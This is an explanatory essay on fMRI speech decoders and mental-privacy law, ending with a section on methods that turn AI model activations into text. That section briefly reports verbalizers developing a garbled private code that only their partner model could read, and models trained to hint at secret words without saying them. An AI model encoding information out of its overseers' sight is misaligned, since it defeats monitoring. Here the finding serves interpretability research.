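In *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, Louis Jalouzot and colleagues conclude that a laboratory with a limited budget does better to scan a few people for a long time than many people briefly. Their decoder ranked about 2,000 passages from stories by how well each matched a scan. The right passage was in the top ten 27% of the time on average for three people with 13.5 hours of training data each, and 6% of the time for people with about four hours each. Guessing would give about 0.5%. (The paper gives 0.05%, which is the chance of ranking the right passage first.) Accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours.

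Pooling data from several people brought little or no improvement, and with a large network it made the results worse for some people. The researchers trained decoders on all 255 possible combinations of their eight participants, using only the stories that everyone had heard. For each participant and group size, they reported the combination that worked best, which should have made pooling look better than it was. Whether the participants had heard the same stories or different ones also made almost no difference.

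The amount of data the new person supplied explains most of the apparent conflict with Tang and Huth. Their transferred decoder, which used 20 hours of story scans from two other people and 70 minutes of alignment data from the new person, scored 9.2. A decoder trained on ten hours from the new person alone scored 15.3. Both studies suggest that an hour of someone's own data is much more useful than an hour of someone else's. Other people's data helps most when there is little data from the person being decoded.

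Some disagreement remains, since the 2026 encoding models still benefited from other people's data after three hours, while Jalouzot and colleagues found no reliable benefit at about four. Both studies used the same public collection of story recordings, so differences between participants probably don't fully explain the disagreement. Their methods differ more. Tang and Huth calculate an explicit map from responses to the same stories, while Jalouzot and colleagues gave each person their own first layer in a neural network and relied on training to align the brains. Jalouzot and colleagues also suggest that alignment may make an encoding model more stable by smoothing out noise, which would not help a decoder like theirs.

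Pooling participants' recordings also helped in Meta's Brain2Qwerty, even though each participant had typed for 10 hours. Typing involves movement, and brain regions for movement vary less between people than those for meaning, so other people's recordings may be easier to use.

In a much larger project, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people and found that accuracy consistently increased with the amount of training data (*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, 2025). Jayalath and Parker Jones found the timing leak in this method. The words in a recorded story have the same durations for every listener, so adding listeners could also help a network learn to use those durations as a clue. The result is therefore weaker evidence for pooling than it appears.

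### The 159-person decoder

Guo and colleagues describe their system, UniDecoder, as a single framework that works across 159 participants, four languages and three kinds of recording. The participants come from four existing datasets. The largest contains fMRI scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

UniDecoder converts every recording into the same kind of numbers, those that a multilingual language model computes for the words the person heard. Most of its weights are shared across participants, but each participant also has a matrix learned from their own recordings. According to the paper, this avoids the need to train separate models. The system still needs data from each person, so the result does not show that it could decode language from a 160th person who had never been in a scanner.

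The researchers compared pooled and individual training in five people. Pooling without the personal matrices reduced accuracy. With the matrices, the pooled system was almost as accurate as decoders trained on each person separately, so pooling required less computing but did not improve decoding.

The benefit appeared with 60% of each person's *Little Prince* training data removed. English speakers' scores then fell to 89% of their previous level, and adding data from other English speakers brought them back to 97%. Adding data from only Chinese and French speakers instead brought them to 93%. This fits the pattern in Tang and Huth's work, but the percentages are hard to interpret. They are ratios of a similarity score that, like BERTScore, can be well above zero for unrelated text. If much of the score does not depend on the scan, a large loss of brain information would produce only a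 small fall. The language model may also have learned parts of *The Little Prince* in training, since the book is widely available.

| Study | Data from the person | Effect of adding other people |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Huth, decoding | 8 to 128 minutes of stories | Better |
| Tang and Huth, encoding models | Minutes to over 3 hours of stories | Better, by a shrinking margin |
| Guo and colleagues, reduced data | 40% of the usual training data | Better |
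| Guo and colleagues, full data | All the training data | About the same |
| Jalouzot and colleagues | About 4 hours of stories | Little or no gain, sometimes worse |

### When training time was a safeguard

"We believe that nobody's brain should be decoded without their co-operation," Tang told Physics World in 2023. At the time, the technology seemed to require that co-operation. A decoder needed up to 16 hours of scans from the person whose brain it would decode, and anyone who lay in a scanner listening attentively for that long was almost certainly willing.

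Airhart (2025) reports in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, a university announcement, that alignment reduces the training time to about an hour. An hour could fit into an ordinary research session or medical appointment, and it would be much easier to pressure or mislead someone into giving up one hour than 16. Airhart also says that the decoder translates thoughts into text, which goes further than the 2024 tests, in which participants listened to stories.

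The new person still has to cooperate. If they move or don't follow the stories or films, the converter will have nothing useful to learn from. Scientific Frontline adds that people can still resist the decoder after training, as they could in 2023. But there is now less assurance that people who cooperate know what they are agreeing to, because, as Tang and Huth point out, the data used for alignment need not resemble the data that someone later decodes. A volunteer might agree to watch a few Pixar shorts without realising that the scans could help adapt a language decoder to their brain.

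The scans might be years old. Reference participants could watch the same films later, and the researchers could build the converter from the stored recordings. Many such recordings exist, including those of the 80 people in the study by Jeganathan and colleagues, who had watched an hour of films for the Human Connectome Project. The project shares its data with researchers without participants' names. Tang and Huth did not test a decoder on old scans from another laboratory, and differences between scanners might make it less accurate. An old film scan would also reveal little by itself, because the decoder would need a second recording of the same person, made while they were hearing or thinking something private. But the person would no longer have to agree to train the decoder, because they would already have supplied the data.

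## What is mental privacy, and how should it be protected?

Broadly, mental privacy is a person's interest in keeping others from learning their mental states or traits without permission. What it covers determines whether it would wrong someone to adapt a decoder to their brain using old scans taken while they watched films. Bioethicists and lawyers disagree about which brain signals need the most protection and whether existing law already provides it.

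### Did the person mean to communicate?

In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong (2026) take both the excitement and the alarm about speech implants seriously. Many people who cannot speak use communication aids controlled by small movements of the eyes, head or fingers. These aids usually produce fewer than 15 words a minute, compared with 150 to 200 for fluent speech. An implant in one clinical trial reached 78 words a minute.

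Sankaran and Chiong explain the alarm by going back to 1888, when the Kodak camera made photography cheap and portable. Strangers could now photograph people in public without asking, and two years later Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy", which shaped modern privacy law. People today are used to companies collecting data about them, and an implant is another device that can do this. Sankaran and Chiong think the new danger is how much detail recordings of language in the brain might reveal about someone's inner life.

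They argue that the degree of danger depends on whether a brain signal carries communicative intent, the intention to express something to others. In a person who speaks English and Chinese, a network of neurons spread across the cortex represents a single concept of a woman, which stays much the same in either language. The speech motor cortex, by contrast, has different activity for the English and Chinese words because the mouth has to move differently to say them. Some of its neurons are only two connections away from the muscles of the vocal tract.

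The argument then runs as follows:

1. Neurons in the speech motor cortex are strongly active mainly when a person tries to speak.
2. People who try to speak usually want someone to hear them.
3. A decoder that reads these neurons will therefore mostly pick up what its user wants to express.
4. The network that represents concepts is also active when a person watches a film, listens to someone else or thinks privately.
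5. A decoder that reads this network may therefore pick up private thoughts as well.

The Texas fMRI decoder supports the claim about concepts, since it worked to some extent on people watching silent films, who were not trying to communicate.

The claim about motor neurons is less certain. Sankaran and Chiong say that most studies support it, but they acknowledge the Stanford finding that the motor cortex also responds to inner speech.

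People can also try to speak without wanting to communicate, as when they mutter to themselves. Conversely, someone with an implant that decodes inner speech may want to share a sentence they never try to say aloud. A device that relied on signs of attempted movement to decide what to output would share the muttering and withhold the sentence.

Sankaran and Chiong admit that their notion of communicative intent is still vague. In a slip of the tongue, the motor signals are strong, but the speaker meant a different word. Similarly, a language model can make the device print "boat" when the user tried to say "sledge". The user meant to communicate, but didn't mean to say "boat". Sankaran and Chiong want future users to help decide how freely a language model may complete or correct their sentences.

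They also reject a policy of supporting motor decoders and banning semantic ones. Stroke, ALS and some forms of dementia can damage the speech motor cortex, and people with that damage may need a decoder that reads other regions. A ban would deny them a treatment in order to prevent a kind of surveillance that does not yet exist.

Sankaran and Chiong propose that journalists ask of any new decoder which part of the brain the signals came from, whether the researchers tested it on signals that nobody meant to communicate, and whether people with speech disabilities helped design it. The question about testing is the most useful because an experiment can answer it, as those in Texas and at Stanford did.

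### Thoughts and traits

In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, a reply in the same journal, Ienca (2026) welcomes this test but thinks it addresses only half the problem. In the narrow sense, mental privacy concerns decoding current mental states, such as what someone is thinking, feeling, remembering or seeing. In the broad sense, it also concerns statistical inferences about traits and risks, such as personality or the chance of developing depression.

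The difference matters, for example, with a speech implant that prints only sentences its user wants to say. Every sentence would pass the test of communicative intent. But recordings from the same electrodes over several years might also show that the user's memory is declining, so anyone with the recordings could learn something the user had never expressed and perhaps did not know.

Ienca argues that the harms differ too. Decoding a thought without permission is wrong largely regardless of what happens afterwards. It makes no difference that decoders only estimate thoughts using a statistical model, since reading a stranger's diary also takes interpretation and is still a violation. Inferring a trait causes harm through the resulting profile, which an employer or insurer could use to reject people or charge them more.

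Ienca therefore proposes separate rules. Decoding a mental state should require informed consent for a specific purpose. Inferring a trait should have to meet tests familiar from data protection law: the use must fit the purpose for which the data were collected, be necessary and proportionate, and have independent oversight. Communicative intent is little help with traits, because people don't intend to produce the signals that reveal traits such as depression risk.

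The boundary is not always clear. Ienca puts fatigue and attention in the broad category, although both are temporary states, and puts feelings in the narrow one. An office headset that reported boredom could belong in either. Regulators also can't sort devices into two groups because, as Ienca points out, developers could take a system that reconstructs sentences and retrain it to infer traits. The distinction works better if regulators apply it to each use of the data. A company that wanted to decode sentences and also look for signs of illness would then have to satisfy both sets of rules, as would the maker of the boredom headset.

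### Who is responsible for later uses?

Lavazza (2026), in *Promises but Also Perils*, warns that even if an implant decoded only intended speech, the research behind it would still produce methods and expertise that other people could adapt. Lavazza compares this to a powerful new explosive that could free people trapped in an underground shelter. The emergency is a good reason to develop and use the explosive, but someone still has to control it afterwards.

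Lavazza concedes that today's implants cannot secretly monitor anyone, and that turning them into surveillance tools would take much more research. But a technology is easier to influence during development than after devices and trained models have spread. For example, employers might begin by monitoring fatigue for safety, and workers who refused might put their jobs at risk.

This concern has historical grounds. Sankaran and Chiong describe a 1970s research programme on using brain surgery and electrical stimulation to control urban unrest. The US National Institute of Mental Health and the Justice Department funded it, and civil rights groups including the NAACP opposed it. The concern also has commercial grounds, because few people have severe speech disorders and companies may look for a larger market to recover their development costs.

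Others can also put research data to new uses without the original team's involvement. For example, RuxyTrace connected the public Stanford recordings to Qwen. That experiment shows how easily others can build on a medical study, though it was not surveillance.

Consent only partly protects mental privacy. Lavazza thinks patients should be free to accept some privacy risk in return for easier communication. That choice should not count as permission to store their recordings indefinitely or train other systems on them. It also doesn't count as consent from other people on whom the same methods might one day be used.

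Lavazza assigns responsibility for those wider risks to researchers, funders, regulators and the public. For each new system, they could ask whether it can decode more than its user means to communicate, and whether its medical purpose requires that ability. The silent keyword that unlocks the Stanford decoder shows that engineers can build in some protection from the start. Lavazza does not say who should decide when a funder thinks a project is too risky but a patient wants it to go ahead. The essay calls for international standards but accepts that they would not bind everyone.

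### Cognitive liberty and neurorights

The legal scholar Nita Farahany starts from a different idea, cognitive liberty. Ienca describes it as a right to self-determination over one's mental life, which mainly protects people against manipulation, coercion and unauthorised changes to how they think. Forced brain stimulation would violate this right even if nobody learned what the person was thinking. Mental privacy protects people against exposure, so a hidden device that recorded their thoughts would violate it even without affecting those thoughts.

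In practice, though, exposing people's thoughts may also interfere with them. Lavazza argues that people need room to consider ideas they will later reject, and that they might start to conform if they knew others could observe their thoughts. If so, there is a good case for one right that covers both exposure and interference. But the evidence is missing. Lavazza says nobody yet knows whether regular users of neurotechnology learn to regulate their own thoughts, and cites a call for research on the question by José Muñoz, of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center.

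Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026), including Farahany, examine brain foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on large collections of brain recordings. They argue that these recordings deserve more protection than text or images, partly because they come from people's bodies and partly because clinics and laboratories have traditionally collected them under strict rules. The second reason seems stronger, since a photograph of a face also records a body. People who gave recordings to a hospital or a study had reason to expect that its rules would continue to apply.

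Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, has campaigned for legal protection of mental privacy since 2017, when he brought together 25 experts known as the Morningside Group. The group proposed a new set of human rights, called neurorights, to protect brain activity and the data it produces. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, Yuste (2025) argues that such protection is now urgent. He warns that employers could use brain data in hiring decisions and insurers could use it to set premiums. The Neurorights Foundation, which grew out of his group's work, examined the user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. All of the companies took full possession of users' data, and most allowed its sale to unspecified third parties.

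Yuste overstates what decoders can do. He writes that the Stanford researchers could detect 125,000 imagined words with 74% precision, but 125,000 was the size of the decoder's vocabulary, and 74% was its accuracy on prompted sentences in the best session. He also says that several studies, including one by Meta, have shown effective language decoding with EEG caps, although Meta's typing decoder got most characters wrong with EEG.

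His concern about the companies does not depend on those figures. A company that owns a customer's recordings can keep them while decoders improve, so weak results today do not guarantee that the recordings will stay unreadable.

### Is existing law enough?

Many critics accept that brain data needs protection but doubt that it needs new human rights. A right to privacy that already covers letters and phone calls should easily cover brain recordings too. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* cites documents from bodies including the UN Human Rights Council and the European Parliament's research service, according to which there is no evident need for neurorights. It adds that the Neurorights Foundation has removed from its website the mission statement calling for new human rights.

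The Berlin Group, an international group of data protection authorities, takes a similar view. According to heise's *No to black mirror fantasies*, the group recommends first applying existing data protection and human rights law more precisely to brain data, and passing new laws only after thorough examination.

Existing law in Europe already offers a good deal of protection. Morrison Foerster's *It's All in Your Head* (2024) summarises a report by Spanish and EU data protection authorities. The report assumes that neural data is personal data, and concludes that at least in some cases it also falls into one of the "special categories" to which EU law gives extra protection. It may qualify because it can identify a person, somewhat as a fingerprint does, or because it concerns their health.

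The best reply from supporters of new laws is that the existing extra protection may cover brain data only in some cases. A company might record brain activity to control a game, without using it to identify players or assess their health, and then argue that the protection does not apply. The Berlin Group itself asks for clearer definitions of terms such as neurodata and mental integrity. The two sides also disagree less in practice than their argument over rights suggests. As Yuste explains, the US state laws he supports mostly add brain data to an existing list of sensitive data, which is close to what the Berlin Group recommends.

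Critics also argue that the alarm goes beyond what the science supports. Sankaran and Chiong cite a 2023 *Vox* headline that presented mind-reading technology as already here, though the research was at an early stage. They compare this with earlier predictions that consumer genetic tests would lead to designer babies and a society divided by genes. Frightening forecasts can even help companies by implying that their products work. The evidence from decoders supports this criticism, since nobody has accurately decoded complete sentences from a person's free-form thoughts.

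Lavazza replies that an inaccurate decoder can still intrude on someone's life if other people trust it. An employer who believed a false report about a worker's thoughts could do as much damage as one with a true report. Better information about accuracy and rules on who may use such reports would both help.

### What the law covers

A law might protect the brain recordings that a language decoder uses, the words it produces, or both. The entries below on decoded words are interpretations of the laws' text, since no court appears to have considered whether the laws cover those words.

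| Text | Brain recordings | Decoded words | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment (2021) | Covered | Covered | Binding, but leaves the details to other laws |
| Colorado's HB 24-1058 (2024) | Covered, but perhaps only if used to identify people | Unclear | Binding |
| California's SB 1223 (2024) | Covered | Unclear | Binding |
| UNESCO's Recommendation (2025) | Covered | Covered | Not binding |
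| European Group on Ethics' Statement (2026) | Covered | Covered | Advice to the European Commission |

Chile was the first country to put such protection in its constitution. The amendment, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), requires the law to protect brain activity in particular, "as well as the information that comes from it". That wording is broad enough to cover fMRI scans, implants and decoded sentences. But the amendment leaves the conditions and restrictions to ordinary legislation. A 2020 bill to supply them was still pending when the first major case reached the Supreme Court.

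Guido Girardi, one of the five senators who proposed the amendment, brought that case himself. He had bought Insight, an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) explains that the free licence he chose gave him no access to his own recordings, while Emotiv's privacy policy let the company keep them and share them with third parties. Muñoz, who wrote the article, contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

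Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly accepted its terms and that the risks he described were hypothetical. It also argued that the data it kept for research was anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law did not cover.

The court ruled for Girardi in August 2023. It held that scientific research requires specific consent that states the purpose, and that accepting a product's terms does not count as such consent. It found that Emotiv had violated the constitutional rights to privacy and to physical and psychological integrity by selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It did not grant his request to halt sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy.

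Both sides of the neurorights debate can find support in this ruling. The court treated the amendment as a direct instruction to protect brain activity, but its reasoning about consent came from an older law on scientific research, and it also relied on the lack of a customs certificate. Garcés Ramírez, in *Protección de datos neuronales*, reports that the ruling's innovations and omissions drew criticism. The case did not involve decoding thoughts, but its principle would still matter for language decoding, because a company that collected recordings for one purpose could not assume that its customers had agreed to their use in decoding research.

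Colorado's law is harder to interpret. *House Bill 24-1058* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of the brain or the wider nervous system that a device can process. This would include the recordings behind any language decoder. But the law lists neural data as sensitive only as a kind of "biological data", which it defines as data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification. A company that turns brain signals into text is not normally trying to identify anyone, so the law may not treat its recordings as sensitive.

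On a strict reading, its recordings would then fall outside the law, but the legislators evidently meant to protect all neural data. Their introduction lists neural data as a separate addition to the sensitive category and states that it always contains information that may link it to an individual. They also had consumer products in mind, noting that health privacy laws already cover devices in medical settings and that regulators typically treat surgical implants as medical tools. The law is therefore more likely to affect a company that sells decoding headsets than a hospital that fits implants.

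The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB24-1058* (2024) records that Yuste testified in favour of the bill. The Colorado House approved the bill by 59 votes to 3, according to LegiScan's *Protect Privacy of Biological Data* (2024), so Yuste was wrong when he later said that all the US state laws passed unanimously.

California's law avoids the problem of identification. Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) quotes its definition of neural data, which covers information from measuring a consumer's nervous system but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". A guess about someone's mood based on their typing speed would not count as neural data, but readings from an EEG headset would. fMRI scans probably count too, although they measure brain activity only indirectly.

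It is less clear whether California's definition includes the sentence a decoder produces. The definition mentions only information generated by a measurement, and the sentence is inferred from that measurement. But the definition also excludes inferences from non-neural information, and legislators would have had little reason to add that exclusion unless they meant to include inferences from neural information.

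Under the law, consumers can also tell a business to use their sensitive information only as needed to provide the service they expect, according to CalMatters' *SB 1223* (2024). Someone who bought a decoding headset could use this right to stop the company from using the recordings for advertising, but not from decoding them. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups opposed the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

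UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology has a wider scope. It includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states (UK National Commission for UNESCO, 2026). That clearly covers a decoded sentence, and it might also cover a mood that software infers from a face. The Recommendation entered into force on 12 November 2025 (Smedley, 2025), but it is non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies (UN News, 2025). A company would have to follow it only if a government turned it into law.

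On 8 September 2026, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published its Statement. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* argues that protecting individuals' data is not enough, because the risks also come from the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices that collects and reuses brain data. *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's recommendations. One is that EU data protection law should protect inferences from brain data as well as the data itself. This would cover both a decoded sentence and a prediction of illness, and so both of Ienca's kinds of mental privacy. The group also wants a review of how well existing EU law fits these systems, which should help show whether the critics of new laws are right.

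### The source of the data or its use

Most of these texts define protected data by its source. Muñoz argues in The Transmitter that the law should instead regulate how people use the data, which would protect individuals without obstructing basic research. Definitions based on the source differ between US states, which complicates the sharing of ordinary brain scans. They can also miss the same harm when it comes from other kinds of data. If an employer inferred depression from typing patterns, California's definition of neural data would not cover those patterns, even if the inference were as accurate as one from EEG.

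There is also a case for protecting neural data itself. The Council of Europe, in draft guidelines, calls it inherently sensitive. Colorado's legislators argue more specifically that people cannot choose what their brain activity discloses and are unlikely to know what others might decode from it in future. Rules about use also depend on someone discovering the misuse, which is difficult once copies of a recording have spread.

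Courts are one setting where a rule about use has clear advantages. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) describes a UN report warning that recordings from gaming or wellness headsets could become evidence against the people who wore them. According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), António Guterres recommends in that report that countries prohibit the compulsory use of several technologies in the justice system, including decoders that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". The recommendation is not binding. The word "claim" is well chosen, because even a decoder that doesn't work can be dangerous in court if it produces fluent sentences, since a jury could not tell from them whether they came from a brain or from random numbers.

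## How are an AI model's internal states put into words?

Researchers put activations into words by having a language model describe them. The methods differ mainly in how that model learns to interpret an activation, and the earliest ones involved no training.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Every time a language model writes a word, it converts its own activations into text. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used this ability to inspect activations from the middle of a calculation:

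1. They run the model on a text and copy the activation for one token at one layer, such as the activation for "CEO".
2. They write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ? →".
3. They run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, replace the placeholder's activation with the copied one.
4. They let the model continue the text.

The pattern in the second prompt leads the model to repeat whatever is in the placeholder's position. If the model writes "CEO", the word almost certainly came from the activation, because the second prompt does not contain it.

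A different prompt produces a description. The researchers gave the chatbot model Vicuna 13B three names, each with a short description, followed by a placeholder for a fourth name. They filled the placeholder with the activation for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from one layer after another.

| Layer of the activation | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
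| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles |

In the first layers, the activation for "Wales" reflects little more than the country, but by layer 6 it also reflects the preceding words, "Diana, Princess of".

The original text did not include Diana's dates. The activation may have contained them, or it may only have identified Diana, with the later layers adding the dates from the model's general knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what a model can produce from an activation, which may be more than the activation contains.

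In their main comparison, the researchers tested whether the activation for a name was enough to recover facts about it, such as a company's chief executive. For chief executives, their method was right 48% of the time, and simple classifiers trained on examples were right 5% of the time. Across 12 kinds of fact, their method did significantly better than the classifiers on six and significantly worse on one. But the researchers counted their method as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens, for any of the layers where they had tried inserting the activation, while they scored only one answer from each classifier. A classifier also cannot output the name of an executive who is missing from its training examples, whereas the language model may have learned that name in its own training.

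Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their prompt asks the model to summarise a message, and the "message" is the activation. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has used up the information in the activation. An activation might contain only "Mount Everest", for example, but the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". They therefore score each word of the description:

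relevancy = p(word | prompt with the activation) − p(word | prompt without it)

Both probabilities are calculated given the earlier words of the description. In an example with invented numbers, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, for a score of 0.89. After "is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, for a score of 0.02. The score separates what the activation contributes from what the language model would have written anyway, much as a noise baseline does for a brain decoder.

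In a test based on text adventure games, SelfIE identified which of two states an object was in with 60% to 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on 100 examples was about as accurate as SelfIE.

Neither method prepares the model for its task. The model has learned to process ordinary words, but here it receives numbers from the middle of another calculation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this mismatch as inherent in methods of this kind. The obvious remedy is to train a verbalizer on activations.

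### Training on questions with known answers

A verbalizer can learn from examples only if researchers know what the activations contain. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) decided the content in advance. They instructed a target model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. A second language model, given the instruction, wrote questions and correct answers about the target model's behaviour. The verbalizer then learned to answer the questions from the activations. In some examples it received activations only from the conversation, not from the instruction, so it had to detect the instruction's effects. The dataset had 16,732 items.

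Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, expanded the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the verbalizer to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it received. Any text can supply examples for this prediction task, because the text contains the answer. They call the resulting verbalizers activation oracles. Training one for Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, took the equivalent of ten hours on a single data-centre chip.

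An oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question. For each placeholder, the program adds the target model's activation (v) to the oracle's own activation (h):

new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here, ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula rescales v to this length so that activations from different layers, which originally vary in size, end up with a similar strength.

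The researchers tested the oracles on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B. Other researchers had trained each copy to give hints for one secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had learned only from the original Gemma, and the secret word was not in the prompt. It named the right word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that used activations did so just 4% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues note that oracles often guess and do not signal when they are unsure.

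In another test, they ran the same prompt through a model before and after extra training, subtracted the first set of activations from the second, and gave the oracle only the difference. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. The oracle identified the subject of that model's extra training, although the prompt had nothing to do with money and the oracle had never received such differences in its own training.

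A question can also suggest its own answer. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a target model that has registered several facts about a user but hasn't concluded from them that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might draw that conclusion itself, and its answer would then describe its own reasoning rather than the target model's.

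*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes faults in both the pirate-style conversations and the prediction of nearby words. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers at once, and training text that the target model wrote. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labelled answers.

### Explaining a model's own computations

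Experiments on the target model are another source of known answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained verbalizers on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a certain feature? A feature is a recurring pattern in a model's activations. Researchers find features with a program called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few patterns from a large learned collection. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is "city names".
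- How would the output change if researchers replaced part of the calculation for "Paris is the capital of" with the same part of the calculation for "Rome is the capital of"?
- Would the model's answer change if they removed part of the prompt, such as a hint that the answer is B?

The researchers can check the answers to the last two questions by making the change and running the model again, which gives firmer evidence than a description written by another language model.

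They also asked whether a model can explain itself better than other models can explain it. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations. They scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where in a text the pattern would be strong, with 100 as a perfect score. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13.

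The size of that gap is misleading, because the two models represent the same text with different lists of numbers. When the researchers first fitted a linear map between the models' activations for the same texts, the larger model's score rose to 34. Tang and Huth used this method, called functional alignment, to transfer decoders between people. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model of the same size and family, scored 49 without such a map. Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals, but the near tie with Llama-3-8B suggests that much of the advantage comes from representing text with similar numbers, which a closely related model can also do.

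### Natural language autoencoders

All these training methods need a question and a known answer, but an audit often begins without either. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced in May 2026, learn from the activations alone after an initial stage of imitation. A description counts as good if another model can rebuild the activation from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the same language model. The first, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, describes each activation in four or five snippets of text. The third, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a final linear step converts its own activation for the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

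If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The program subtracts each number in ĥ from the matching number in h, squares the differences and adds them up. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from using the average activation, h̄, as the estimate every time:

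FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor estimated them as 0.8 and 0.6. The squared distance between the original and the estimate would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average activation were 0.4 and 0.4, its squared distance from the original would be 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. For this one activation, the FVE would be 1 − 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.6.

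#### Starting from summaries

Training the two models together from scratch did not work, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when given an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with summaries. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the target model's activation for the last token, and gave the cut passages to Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it for the most important features a language model would use to predict what came next. One passage on Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote that the name "Joseon" needed completing, that the passage was in the style of a formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow.

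The verbalizer then learned to produce each summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This stage usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final score.

Opus 4.5 received the text but not the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses about what another model might be computing. The researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, and the output of the finished NLAs still has the style of the summaries.

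#### Learning by reconstruction

The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, and the descriptions that lead to the smallest errors get the highest rewards. The reconstructor also learns, by ordinary regression, to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing too differently from how it wrote before this stage.

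Training raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 data-centre chips.

The loss measures only the distance between two lists of numbers, so it doesn't directly reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while their FVE went up. The reconstructor could evidently use this text, so the two models had developed a private code. A false detail can also persist through training, because it doesn't raise the loss if the reconstructor ignores it, and it may even lower the loss if it points to the right subject.

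Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the trained NLAs used a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. However, the quality of the writing declined steadily during training.

A system that rebuilds activations well from text may still describe them poorly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar system that Chalnev developed independently in 2026. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the system could convert activations to text and back, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers were better than the system at sorting the same activations into categories.

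Anthropic's evidence that descriptions improve along with the FVE comes from five tests in which the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as the increase from 83% to 86% on one classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA.

The researchers also trained NLA verbalizers to answer the questions from Pan and colleagues, to test whether reconstruction training had given them a general skill. The verbalizers did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. However, models whose only earlier training was to reproduce the words before an activation were often just as good and took less compute to train, and further reinforcement learning did not reliably help. Reconstruction training may therefore add little to a verbalizer's ability to answer questions beyond what simpler training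 provides.

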